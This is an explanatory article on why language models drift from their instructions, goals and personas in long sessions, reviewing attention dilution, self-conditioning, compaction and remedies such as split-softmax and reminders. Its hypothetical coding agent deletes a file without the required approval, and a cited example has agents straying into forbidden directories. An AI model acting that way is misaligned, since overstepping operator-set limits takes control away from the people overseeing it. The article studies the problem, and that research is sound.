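# Why language models drift from their instructions and persona in long contexts

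## What drift is and how a language model reads its context

A language model drifts when, over a long session, it gradually departs from the instructions, goal or character it started with. In a hypothetical example, a company sets up a coding agent, which is a language model that repeatedly issues a command and receives the result. The company's first instruction is to ask before deleting any file. For the first few hours the agent asks every time, but at step 300 it deletes a file of test data without asking and continues working. Nobody has retrained the model or withdrawn the instruction, which is still at the top of the text the model reads.

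Drift means that lapses become more frequent as the session goes on, so one lapse like this is not enough to show it. If the agent skips the question on 1% of deletions throughout the session, it has about a 40% chance of at least one lapse in 50 deletions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395), even though its behaviour has not changed. Researchers have proposed several causes of drift, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how text enters a model.

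### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next token, including its own earlier outputs. The maximum length of the context is called the context window, which in current models can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

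A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of text. Lambert (2026) describes the format in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw language models into assistants. Each message, or turn, has a role (system, user or assistant), and special marker tokens separate the messages. The system prompt comes first and holds the operator's instructions. In an agent, the results of commands join the same sequence. In an example meant only to illustrate formatting, Lambert's system prompt asks for a chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate, but the reply to the user's first question is "Oh just 6." When the user asks a follow-up, the model reads both the pirate instruction and a conflicting precedent, a reply under its own role marker that isn't in pirate style.

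The weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a session. The next-token probabilities depend on the weights and the context, and only the context changes between step 1 and step 300. Random choice among likely tokens can make two runs differ, but it does not produce a steady trend. So any steady shift in the agent's behaviour must come from the context.

### How attention weighs the context

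Earlier tokens influence later ones through attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and that most current language models use. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To process the newest token, number n, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, which gives a score sⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

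αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the context has three tokens, the first from the system prompt and the other two from the user, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The system prompt's attention share, the fraction of the head's weight that falls on it, is 0.665. If we add 100 tokens with a score of 0 each, the sum rises to 111.11 and the share falls to 0.067, although the system prompt's score is unchanged. Dilution is this fall in a fixed text's share as the context around it grows. Its size depends on the scores of the new tokens. If each of the 100 had scored −5, the share would have fallen only to 0.63. Heavy dilution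 is therefore possible but not guaranteed, so we have to measure real heads to find out whether they stop attending to the system prompt.

Vaswani's design also blocks attention to later tokens when the model generates text, so text that arrives at step 300 cannot alter the vectors that the model computed for the system prompt at step 1. Those vectors stay the same as long as the original text stays in place, but newer tokens can vary in how much they draw on them and in what else they draw on.

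Activations are the vectors that a model's layers compute for each token. They carry the model's working representation of the text from layer to layer, and anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record them.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples in its context, without any change in its weights. If a user gives the model a few English sentences with their French translations, and then one more English sentence, the model will usually translate it into French. The model can pick up a pattern in the same way even when nobody meant it as an example.

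Compaction replaces a long context with a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. Agent software often does this well before the context window is full. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as difficult because the model writing the summary has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the later steps will need.

### Instruction drift, goal drift and persona drift

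Instruction drift occurs when a model follows an instruction less and less as a session goes on. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term to describe chatbots that gradually stop following their system prompts. It is the easiest kind of drift to measure when a program can check compliance, as with an instruction to always reply in French.

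Goal drift is the movement of an agent's actions away from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, illustrate it with a coding agent that may modify only certain files and gradually strays into forbidden directories. This example is close to instruction drift, since a limit on which files to modify is a rule about means. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) defines goal drift just as broadly, as any divergence from the behaviour specified in the system prompt. An agent can still show one kind of drift without the other. If the invented agent's task is to clean up a code base, its unannounced deletion may serve that task, in which case it has drifted from its instruction but not from its goal. The reverse happens if an agent asks before every deletion but has begun deleting files to save on storage bills.

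Persona drift is when a model's manner, stated identity or character moves away from what it was trained or told to have. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models that slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour unlike their usual character. Drift can also be mild. In an example from *ContextEcho* (2026), a model denies having preferences in a fresh chat but names Python as its favourite language after a long coding session. A default character comes from training, so the context may contain no text that describes it. If a model's character shifts even though its system prompt is empty, the cause can't be the dilution of an opening instruction.

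### Long inputs also lower accuracy in general

A model that does everything worse on long inputs will also follow instructions worse, and it would be misleading to count all of that as drift. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that models do worse on long inputs. It gave models a question and up to 30 passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy followed a U shape, highest when the passage was at the very beginning or end. When the passage was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo could score below the 56.1% it got with no passages at all. These were 2023 models, and the result is now mostly of historical interest. Even taken at face value, it would not predict that a system prompt fades, because the system prompt sits at the beginning. An instruction that a user gives in the fifth turn is more likely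 to be affected, since it ends up in the middle as the session grows.

More recent work finds that length itself hurts performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question. In a separate test, they had the models recite the problem word for word to check that they could still find it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Replacing the filler with blank space usually reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. When they masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it, both open models in the test still lost at least 7.9 points on every task at 30,000 tokens.

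Accuracy fell even when the extra tokens were masked. Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, so they cannot dilute attention. The remaining difference was the greater distance between the information and the question. A drop in compliance as the context grows is therefore not, on its own, evidence of dilution. The closed models that Du and colleagues tested with blank space were generally steadier. GPT-4o, for instance, lost 7 points on school mathematics at 30,000 tokens and none on adding up variables.

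Irrelevant text can also impair newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages of Shakespeare before hard problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% and its reasoning became about two thirds shorter. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6% with and without the Shakespeare. Another model, Qwen3-32B, mainly cut back on the checking that follows a first candidate answer. Its reasoning traces showed no sign of confusion and mentioned the irrelevant text briefly, if at all. In one test, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from existing traces and had the model continue. It finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler. An agent that checks its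 work less might well delete a file without asking, even if the instruction to ask first has not itself lost influence.

Obeying a rule in a long text also differs from answering questions about the text. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes a standing instruction as an always-on rule, not the answer to a query. A question directs the model to the relevant passage, but when an agent is working on a failing test, nothing directs it to a rule about deletions. The agent may recite the rule correctly when asked and break it ten steps later. High retrieval scores are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist drift.

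### Separating length from content

Researchers use a length-matched control, a context of the same length but with neutral content, to separate drift caused by what happened in a session from the general effect of length. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent asks before 98% of deletions at the start and before 60% after 100,000 tokens of real work. In the control, it gets the same instruction, then 100,000 tokens of unrelated prose, then an occasion to delete something, and it asks 90% of the time. Length then accounts for 8 points of the 38-point fall, and the content of the session accounts for the other 30.

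Removing material from the context raises the same problem. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations in which users had revealed a task piece by piece, and replaced each of the model's intermediate replies with the single word "Acknowledged". On 264 conversations, the final answers improved by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the removal of the model's earlier replies or the shorter context could have caused the improvement, so they ran the replay again with the word repeated until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, so shortening the context cannot explain the improvement, at least in these conversations.

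Neutral filler is hard to find. Hundreds of repetitions of one word are unusual input for a model, and text on the same subject as the task can act as a set of examples. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) addresses this by comparing fillers: mathematics problems with worked solutions, the problems alone, and unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. In a study of drift, the filler should above all not show anyone, including the model, following or breaking the rule being tested.

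### Four proposed causes and what each predicts

The table lists four proposed causes of drift. Self-conditioning is the effect of a model's own earlier outputs on its later ones. The predictions are for each cause acting alone, with replacement text the same length as the outputs it replaces.

| Proposed cause | What changes in the context | Pad with neutral text | Replace the model's past outputs | Repeat the instruction late | Compare before and after a summary |
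|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker attention to the prompt (dilution) | The prompt stays the same while the text around it grows | Drift appears | Drift remains | Compliance recovers | Compliance improves if the summary keeps the instruction, because the context is shorter |
| The model's own outputs (self-conditioning) | Each output, lapses included, joins the context | Little or no drift | Drift shrinks or disappears | Partial recovery, since the lapses are still there | Compliance improves if the summary leaves the lapses out |
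| Accumulated examples (in-context learning) | Instances of contrary behaviour pile up, whoever wrote them | Little or no drift | Drift remains where the examples come from users, documents or other agents | Partial recovery, weaker as examples increase | Compliance improves if the summary leaves the examples out |
| Compaction | A summary takes the place of the original text | No drift unless the padding triggers a summary | No direct effect | Recovery, if the instruction was what went missing | Compliance drops abruptly at the summary |

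Repeating the instruction helps under all four causes, so a reminder that works is weak evidence about why the model drifted. Padding and replacement are more informative. Self-conditioning and accumulated examples are the hardest pair to separate, because a model's past outputs are themselves examples. They can be tested by checking whether the same behaviour influences the model as much when the context attributes it to someone else. In a real session, one cause can also lead to another. For example, dilution might lead to the first unapproved deletion, which then stays in the context as an example for the second.

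Measuring activations is a way to observe drift, but it does not add a fifth row to the table. Lu and colleagues, for example, reduce the activations in each reply to a single number that tracks how close the model is to its usual assistant character. A fall in this number can reveal persona drift as it happens. Because the weights stay the same throughout, something in the context must have changed the activations, and identifying it still takes experiments like those in the table.

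## The 2024 self-chat experiment and the attention-decay hypothesis

The claim that models drift because they attend less and less to their opening instruction comes largely from one paper, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues had chatbots talk to each other and found that the chatbots' compliance and their attention to the system prompt both fell as the conversations went on. The final version, published under a new title at the Conference on Language Modeling, introduced the term "instruction drift".

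### Two copies of a chatbot in conversation

The experiment uses two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt. One plays the user and the other is the agent being tested. In the paper's example, the user copy has to be very happy and respond with lots of joy, and the agent has to always reply in French. The user copy opens with a randomly chosen starter, such as a question about celebrity culture, and they then talk for eight rounds, or 16 messages.

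After the conversation ends, the researchers go back to each round, replace the user's message with a fixed probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and let the agent answer. A short program scores the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score is a language detector's confidence that the answer is in French. The researchers never add the probes or their answers to the conversation. They ask the same question in every round, so a falling score cannot come from harder questions.

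Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts of this kind, each with its own probe and scoring program. The prompts fall into five categories: multiple-choice responses, the agent's character, the format of the answer, memorized facts, and the language of the reply. The main test ran 200 conversations between random pairs of prompts on LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The average score fell gradually over the eight rounds, a decline the paper plots as a curve but doesn't quantify. In the same test, GPT-3.5 followed its system prompts more closely, but its score still fell by 10%. LLaMA2's context window is only 4,096 tokens, so the decline occurred in contexts that are very short by current standards.

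### The agent picks up its partner's instruction

In a side experiment, the researchers tested the agent with the probe for its partner's instruction. In the French example, this means checking whether the agent has become joyful. The score rose over the rounds, even though the agent could see only the partner's messages, not the partner's system prompt.

Dilution alone doesn't predict this. If the system prompt only lost influence, the agent should return to its default manner, which wouldn't be joyful in one conversation and follow an unusual answer format in another. Accumulated examples are a better explanation, because the partner's messages form a pattern that the model continues. Once the agent has written a joyful reply, self-conditioning may add to the effect. Dilution could still contribute by weakening the instruction that competes with the pattern, but we can't tell from the experiment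 how much.

Li and colleagues also tried conversations in which the user copy had no system prompt. The agent still drifted, so drift does not require a partner with a contrary instruction. This control does not remove contrary examples from the context, though. The user copy presumably writes ordinary English, which is a contrary example for an agent that should reply in French, and the agent's own earlier lapses also remain in the context. Neither version includes a length-matched control, so length and content grow together throughout.

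Newer models also pick up their partner's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or supplies, and used GPT-4o to judge whether either had slipped into the other's role. They tested 22 configurations of the customer agent, using models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as well as Gemini, Claude and Llama. Slips occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the configuration, and typically after seven or more turns. The rate averaged 32.8% for reasoning models, only slightly below the 37.7% for the others, and was 9.1% for the older and smaller Llama-3.1-70B. Customer agents slipped more often than sellers, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because training data contain more text written from a company's side. Dilution does not easily explain this difference, since two agents in the same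 conversation have contexts of similar length, although they often ran on different models.

### The attention share within and between turns

Li and colleagues tracked π(t), the share of attention that goes to the system prompt when the model processes the token at position t. They measured it in one head of LLaMA2-7B, the 11th in layer 24, over 12 conversations. π(t) stayed nearly flat while the agent was writing a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

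Uniform attention would produce a different curve. If a head gave every token the same weight, π(t) would be m/t, where m is the number of tokens in the system prompt, and would fall with each new token, whoever wrote it. With a system prompt of 100 tokens, a user message of 50 and a reply of 250, the share would fall from 0.67 to 0.25 during the reply, and another user message of 50 tokens would only lower it to 0.22. Nearly all of the fall would happen during the reply, where the measured curve is flat. In this head, then, the weight given to a reply's tokens must come mainly from other parts of the conversation, while the weight given to a new user message comes from the system prompt.

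The evidence is thin because it comes from one of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, while the main behavioural test used the 70-billion-parameter chat model. The researchers also compared the 7B model before and after RLHF, the training on human preferences that helps turn a raw model into an assistant. After RLHF, the model gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention, but that share still declined.

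### The cone argument

Li and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer to explain the flat stretches and the drops. Its layers contain only attention, and its final vector, scaled to length 1, is used directly as the next token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input).

The argument relies on convex cones, which are sets of vectors that contain every positively weighted sum of their members. One example is the set of all vectors pointing into an ice-cream cone with its tip at the origin. Real embeddings won't fit a cone C exactly, so the argument uses an approximate cone C^ε. A vector w lies in C^ε if it splits into a part u inside C and a part v at right angles to everything in C, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε‖w‖.

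Suppose that the tokens of the system prompt lie in C^ε, and that the matrices each head applies to its inputs map C^ε into itself. A head's output is a sum of such vectors with positive weights, because softmax weights are always positive. Adding these outputs layer by layer produces only further positive sums, so the next token stays close to the cone, and the same reasoning applies to the token after it. If the cone lies within an angle θ of a central direction, the tolerance grows to at most

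ε̃ = ε / √(ε² + cos²θ · (1 − ε²))

however long the reply. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 30°, ε̃ is about 0.115. The model's own text therefore stays close to where the system prompt put it.

A user's tokens don't have to lie in the cone. If they point in random directions, about 4D of them are enough to make the cone fill the whole space with high probability, where D is the dimension of the vectors. For LLaMA2-70B, D is 8,192, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's context window. A smaller expansion is more relevant here. If the user's tokens only raise the cone's dimension from d₁ to d₂, the original region makes up a fraction of the new one on the order of ε^(d₂ − d₁). With ε = 0.1 and five extra dimensions, that is about one part in 100,000.

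Both results describe the region where tokens can lie, but not how tokens are distributed within it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The proof barely uses the attention share π(t) and requires only that the weights be positive. It holds whether π(t) is 0.9 or 0.01, so the argument is consistent with the measured curve but does not derive it.

It also implies that a model writing without interruption should keep following its instruction, but at least one small model doesn't. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens in a single response. Only 31% of the samples were in French throughout. The forced length makes this a somewhat artificial test, since part of the late text was filler the model wrote after finishing its story.

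### Split-softmax, repetition and guidance

If the model pays too little attention to the system prompt, one can force it to pay more. Split-softmax does this while the model runs, without retraining. In every head and for every new token, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the attention weights as usual and add up those on the system prompt to get π.
2. Replace π by πᵏ, where k is a setting between 0 and 1. Because π is below 1, πᵏ is larger than π whenever k is below 1.
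3. Multiply each weight on the system prompt by πᵏ/π, and every other weight by (1 − πᵏ)/(1 − π), so that the total is still 1.

With k = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values of k give a stronger boost. If the share has fallen to 0.067 and k is 0.5, the new share is √0.067, or about 0.26, so each weight on the system prompt grows almost fourfold and the others shrink by about a fifth. With the same k, a share of 0.665 would rise only to 0.815, so the boost is largest where the share is lowest. The relative weights within the prompt and within the conversation stay the same.

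Li and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One inserts the system prompt again before the user's messages, with a probability that sets the strength. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model once with the system prompt s and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

log p̂ = log p(without s) + γ · [log p(with s) − log p(without s)]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary prompting. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) had tested the method on chatbots in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, using 1,740 combinations of system and user prompts. At γ = 3, evaluators judged its output better at following the system prompt 75% of the time, with no loss of relevance to the user's request.

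All three methods can damage the model's other abilities, so the researchers compared them at equal losses of accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam whose questions they put to the agent in the fourth turn. They used LLaMA2-chat-70B and only five system prompts, one from each category, which give 20 ordered pairs. At any given loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the agent at least as close to its instruction as the other two methods did, averaged over the conversation.

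The round-by-round results are less favourable to split-softmax. With each method set to lower the MMLU score by about 0.5, guidance worked remarkably well in the first round and then faded. Split-softmax did better than repetition at first but worse in the later rounds, where drift is the problem. An average over all rounds weights early and late gains equally. Repetition does use much of the context window, which mattered more when the window was 4,096 tokens than it does now.

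### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

Li and colleagues say their attention measurement shows "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay. They hypothesize that the decay causes the drift, and split-softmax is the closest they come to testing this.

The method's success is good evidence that attention to the system prompt affects compliance, but much weaker evidence that a loss of attention caused the drift. Extra attention to the system prompt could offset the influence of accumulated examples, or of the model's own lapses, even if π(t) had stayed constant. The timing also fits poorly with the decay explanation, because a method that worked by undoing decay should have its advantage late in the conversation.

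A better test would boost attention to the prompt just enough to cancel the dilution, and would give another stretch of text the same boost as a placebo. Xiang did roughly this with Pythia-160m, a small model without instruction training. Xiang put the same human-written text after two different prompts and measured how much the model's internal vectors still differed as the text went on. The difference shrank roughly as a power of the text's length. Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the context length, which would exactly cancel dilution in a head with uniform attention. In the last layer, the exponent of the decay fell from 0.65 to 0.25, where 0 would mean no forgetting. The placebo, which boosted the start of the text after the prompt instead, lowered it only to 0.53.

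Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for forgetting in these networks. The placebo makes this a stronger result than anything in the 2024 paper, but it concerns traces of a prompt inside a small model, not whether a model follows an instruction. The boost also disturbed the model, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. A version tuned separately for each head raised it by at least 140%.

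Xiang's test of actual compliance gives less support to the attention-decay account. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to write in French over eight turns while the user asked in English for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, 78% of conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 84% and 91% for two strengths of the growing boost, and 84% and 88% for constant boosts of the same average strength. A constant boost raises the prompt's share of attention, but that share still falls as the context grows, so the constant boost should have worked less well if decay were the problem. Each condition had only 32 conversations, and none of the differences is statistically significant, but the results tentatively suggest that extra attention to an instruction helps whether or not it reverses a decline.

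Attention share is also an imperfect measure of influence. A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains in its analysis of conflicting instructions, so a heavily weighted token may contribute little. Xiang found that attention weights in trained models were a misleading guide to how much of the prompt survived, because some tokens, often including the first, receive a lot of weight but carry no information specific to the prompt. π(t) includes the weight on the first token, so part of it may be weight of this kind.

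Later methods nonetheless use attention as a practical tool. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) introduced a method that raises the instruction's share of attention to a target of 0.1 when it is lower, and tested it on models as large as Qwen2.5-72B. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such steering as a general way to improve instruction following, without assuming that attention has decayed. The fundamental cause of drift that Li and colleagues name in their conclusion is a mismatch between training on single exchanges or plain text and use in long dialogues. That mismatch could cause drift through its effect on attention, but in that case a model trained differently might keep to its instructions in equally long contexts.

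### Tests on newer models

None of the newer studies repeats the self-chat protocol exactly, but drift over many turns persists. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports results from SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations with constraints taken from real conversations. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. When a new constraint replaced the old one partway through, compliance returned to its initial level and then fell faster than before. Under uniform attention, the second decline should be slower, because an instruction that arrives in an already long context starts with a small share of attention, and each further token reduces that share by a smaller proportion. Leftover examples of the old constraint may explain the faster decline.

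Other results suggest that the content of the turns matters more than their number. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write research proposals under fixed constraints. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 for a single proposal, 3.66 after six turns in which the user kept writing "Continue", and 3.45 after six turns of requests for more novelty and more components. The small gap between the first two figures may be due to a change of judge. A different judge scored the "Continue" runs for one of the seven models, and elsewhere in the study it scored that model 0.81 points lower than the other judge did, enough to lower the average by about 0.12. Six turns is a short session, however, which Kruthof chose in order to separate drift from forgetting.

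The same models could restate their instructions with 97.3% accuracy while their proposals departed from them. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) reports a similar gap in GPT-4o, which reproduced most earlier instructions word for word but still failed to follow them. The models had not lost the instructions, but this is compatible with the attention hypothesis, since only the request to restate the instructions directs the model back to them. Attention maps in the 2025 study show weight concentrated on the latest instruction, but this again shows only that the attention pattern and the failure occur together, not that one causes the other.

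Repeating the full instruction at the end of the context only partly reduces drift, which suggests that dilution isn't the whole problem. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models playing a student with ADHD. Repeating the whole persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Each repetition was visible for only one reply, which limits what it could do. But a third kind of message, also visible for one reply, reduced the rate by 87%. A separate model wrote this message after comparing the student's recent behaviour with ratings from the start of the conversation, and in two to four sentences it named the behaviour that had become too strong or too weak. That model used the same rating items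 that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift, which probably inflates the result. Even so, the full persona description appeared just as late in the context and reduced drift by less than half as much.

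## How fast a model's internal state forgets its prompt

An attention share measures where a head attends, but not how much information about the prompt reaches later tokens. Xiang measured that information in the activations and found that it declines steadily as more text follows the prompt. Xiang attributes the decline to dilution.

### Dilution in numbers

Under uniform attention, a prompt of P tokens followed by t other tokens has an attention share of

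P / (P + t)

For a 500-token system prompt, the share is 33.3% after 1,000 further tokens, 4.8% after 10,000 and 0.5% after 100,000. Once t is much larger than P, the share is close to P/t, so ten times as much text reduces the share to about a tenth.

Trained heads are not uniform, but we can still put an upper limit on the share. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and the lowest score that a head computes for the newest token. The softmax denominator has P + t terms, and each is at least as large as the exponential of the lowest score. No single token can therefore have a weight above e^Δ/(P + t), and the prompt's share is at most

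P · e^Δ / (P + t)

Δ = 0 gives the uniform case. In an untrained Pythia-160m, Xiang found a typical gap of about 2. Since e² is about 7.4, a 500-token prompt could hold at most 3.7% of the attention after 100,000 tokens. In the first three layers of the trained model, the typical gap was 17 to 18, and e¹⁷ is about 24 million. At a gap of 17, the limit drops below 100% only after about 12 billion tokens. A head with that gap could keep more than 99% of its weight on a single prompt token even if 100,000 others followed, provided they all had the lowest score. We therefore can't use the limit to determine whether a trained head dilutes its prompt within a real context window.

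### Two prompts, one continuation

Xiang put the same Wikipedia passage after both prompts, so any difference in activations at the same token must come from the prompts. If the model had instead generated its own text after each prompt, differences between the texts would also have affected the activations.

The main test used 100 prompt pairs of each of four kinds: two sentences that differ by one word, a sentence and its paraphrase, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Each pair had eight continuations, and averaging over them isolates the part of the difference in activations that doesn't depend on what follows the prompt. Xiang also tracked how much the activations vary from one continuation to another. In the trained models this variation stayed about the same, so as the difference between the two prompts' activations shrinks, it becomes harder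 to tell which prompt the model was given.

The difference shrinks with distance t roughly as t^(−α). An α of 1 would match the P/t decline under uniform attention, and an α of 0 would mean no forgetting. Beyond the first layers, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained networks of the same design. In the last layer that Xiang measured in Pythia-160m, α averages 0.66 after training and 0.36 before. At these averages, the difference at 1,024 tokens is about 6% of its size at 16 tokens in the trained model and about 22% in the untrained one.

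Training therefore makes the network forget faster. The change comes early, between steps 128 and 512 of 143,000, when the model has trained on roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens. But an untrained network also forgets, even though its random weights contain nothing learned from text. Shuffling the sentences of the continuation changes its exponents by at most 0.01. So the basic decline can't come from training on documents whose later pages have little to do with their opening.

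Large and small differences between two prompts fade at about the same proportional rate. In the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change, although differences between paraphrases faded more slowly, at 0.59.

Extending these curves to the length of an agent session would be risky. The measurements stop at about 1,000 tokens for most Pythia runs and 2,048 for the Qwen2.5 models. In the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decline slowed over the last doubling of length, to exponents between 0.23 and 0.57. Xiang traces the slowdown in the first layer to attention that oscillates with distance around the 1/t law. By 100,000 tokens, the difference would shrink to 6% of its size at 1,000 tokens with an exponent of 0.6, but to 25% with 0.3.

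### The direct path and the relay

Information about the prompt can reach a late token in two ways. On the direct path, the late token attends to the prompt itself. On the relay path, it attends to a token in between whose activations already contain information from the prompt. For instance, token 500 of the continuation might attend to token 10, which attended to the prompt one layer earlier. Relay is different from self-conditioning. The text is identical in both of Xiang's runs, and only the activations computed for it differ.

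The first layer has no relay, because the continuation's tokens enter it with identical vectors in both runs. In that layer, α was between 0.74 and 0.97 in the trained models, fairly close to pure dilution. In the later layers of an untrained Pythia-160m, relay made up 73% to 97% of the squared difference at the end of the measured range. The relayed part hardly faded, while the direct part shrank about as fast as expected under uniform attention. The untrained network forgets its prompt slowly because early tokens keep passing on information from the prompt.

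At step 512 of training, the relayed part had also begun to fade, with exponents of about 0.4 to 0.5. Xiang concludes that training suppresses relay. In the middle and late layers of the fully trained network, the direct part fades with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part with about 0.2, but their sum fades with about 0.6. The sum can shrink faster than either part because the two point in partly opposite directions and increasingly cancel. Xiang treats only the sum as reliable in the fully trained network, so the claim that training suppresses relay rests mainly on checkpoints from very early in training.

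There is separate evidence that the direct path matters for an assigned persona. *As X, Do Y* (2026) tested eight personas on three tasks each and found typical signs of the persona in the next 80 tokens in 16 of the 24 cases. Removing the persona's contribution from the activations at the prompt's last token, in one middle layer, still left signs in 15 cases. Deleting the persona text left them in only 1. The model was evidently using the persona description as it wrote, rather than depending on a single stored summary. But 80 tokens is very short, so this is weak evidence about long sessions.

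### A theorem that applies only in the very long run

Xiang also proves that forgetting is unavoidable in the limit. For a transformer with L layers, the difference between the two runs in the final layer is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model's weights but not on P or t. The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer only the direct path exists, and the limit on the attention share makes its contribution at most a multiple of P/t. In each later layer, relay can add an average of the differences at all earlier positions. The average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/t is about (ln t)/t, so each layer after the first can contribute one more factor of ln t. Logarithms grow so slowly that the difference must eventually fall almost as fast as 1/t.

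The theorem assumes that attention scores are bounded and that activations stay away from zero before the model rescales them. Xiang checked the second assumption only on the texts in the study. The theorem also doesn't cover models in which a layer attends only to a window of recent tokens.

At the lengths Xiang measured, the bound is too large to be informative for trained networks. C contains the enormous factor that comes from the gap between scores. Even without C, the bound is (12 + 6.9)¹¹/1,000, or about 10¹¹, for 12 layers and t = 1,000. The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

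The result also limits only the prompt's influence on each individual token, given the text before it. The sum of 1/t over all later tokens grows without limit, so the prompt's small effects could still add up over a long session, though the theorem doesn't establish whether they do.

### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang tried to cancel dilution by adding s · ln((P + t)/P) to the scores of the prompt's tokens, where s sets the strength of the boost. The table shows the effect this would have on a 500-token prompt in a head that otherwise attends uniformly.

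| Tokens after the prompt | Share without boost | Share with s = 0.5 | Share with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 46.4% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 18.6% | 51.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 6.6% | 50.1% |

At full strength, the share levels off near one half. This nearly eliminated forgetting in an untrained Pythia-160m, leaving exponents of 0.06 to 0.10. In the trained model, it only slowed forgetting and raised perplexity by 16%. Half strength gave a better trade-off, lowering α in the last measured layer from 0.65 to 0.48 while raising perplexity by 2.6%. A half-strength placebo, applied to the start of the continuation, left α almost unchanged at 0.63.

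The placebo had a larger effect in the middle of the network. In layer 6, the full boost lowered α from 0.56 to 0.11, and the placebo lowered it to 0.34, about half as much. Xiang's explanation is that the tokens just after the prompt already carry its trace, so boosting attention to them relays it. The placebo is therefore not entirely neutral, and comparing it with the full boost probably understates how much attention to the prompt, direct or relayed, affects the trace.

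Some of the increase in perplexity comes from the test material. The Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts, so extra attention to the prompt made them harder to predict. In a smaller preliminary run, the full boost raised perplexity by 14% on human-written text and by 8% on text the model had generated from the prompt.

In the forced-length French test, the boost at half strength raised the share of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's samples that stayed in French throughout from 31% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 84% and reached 94% to 100% with every boost tried, including those that did not grow with the context. But boosting also raised the share of the 1.5B model's outputs that talked about the instruction in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

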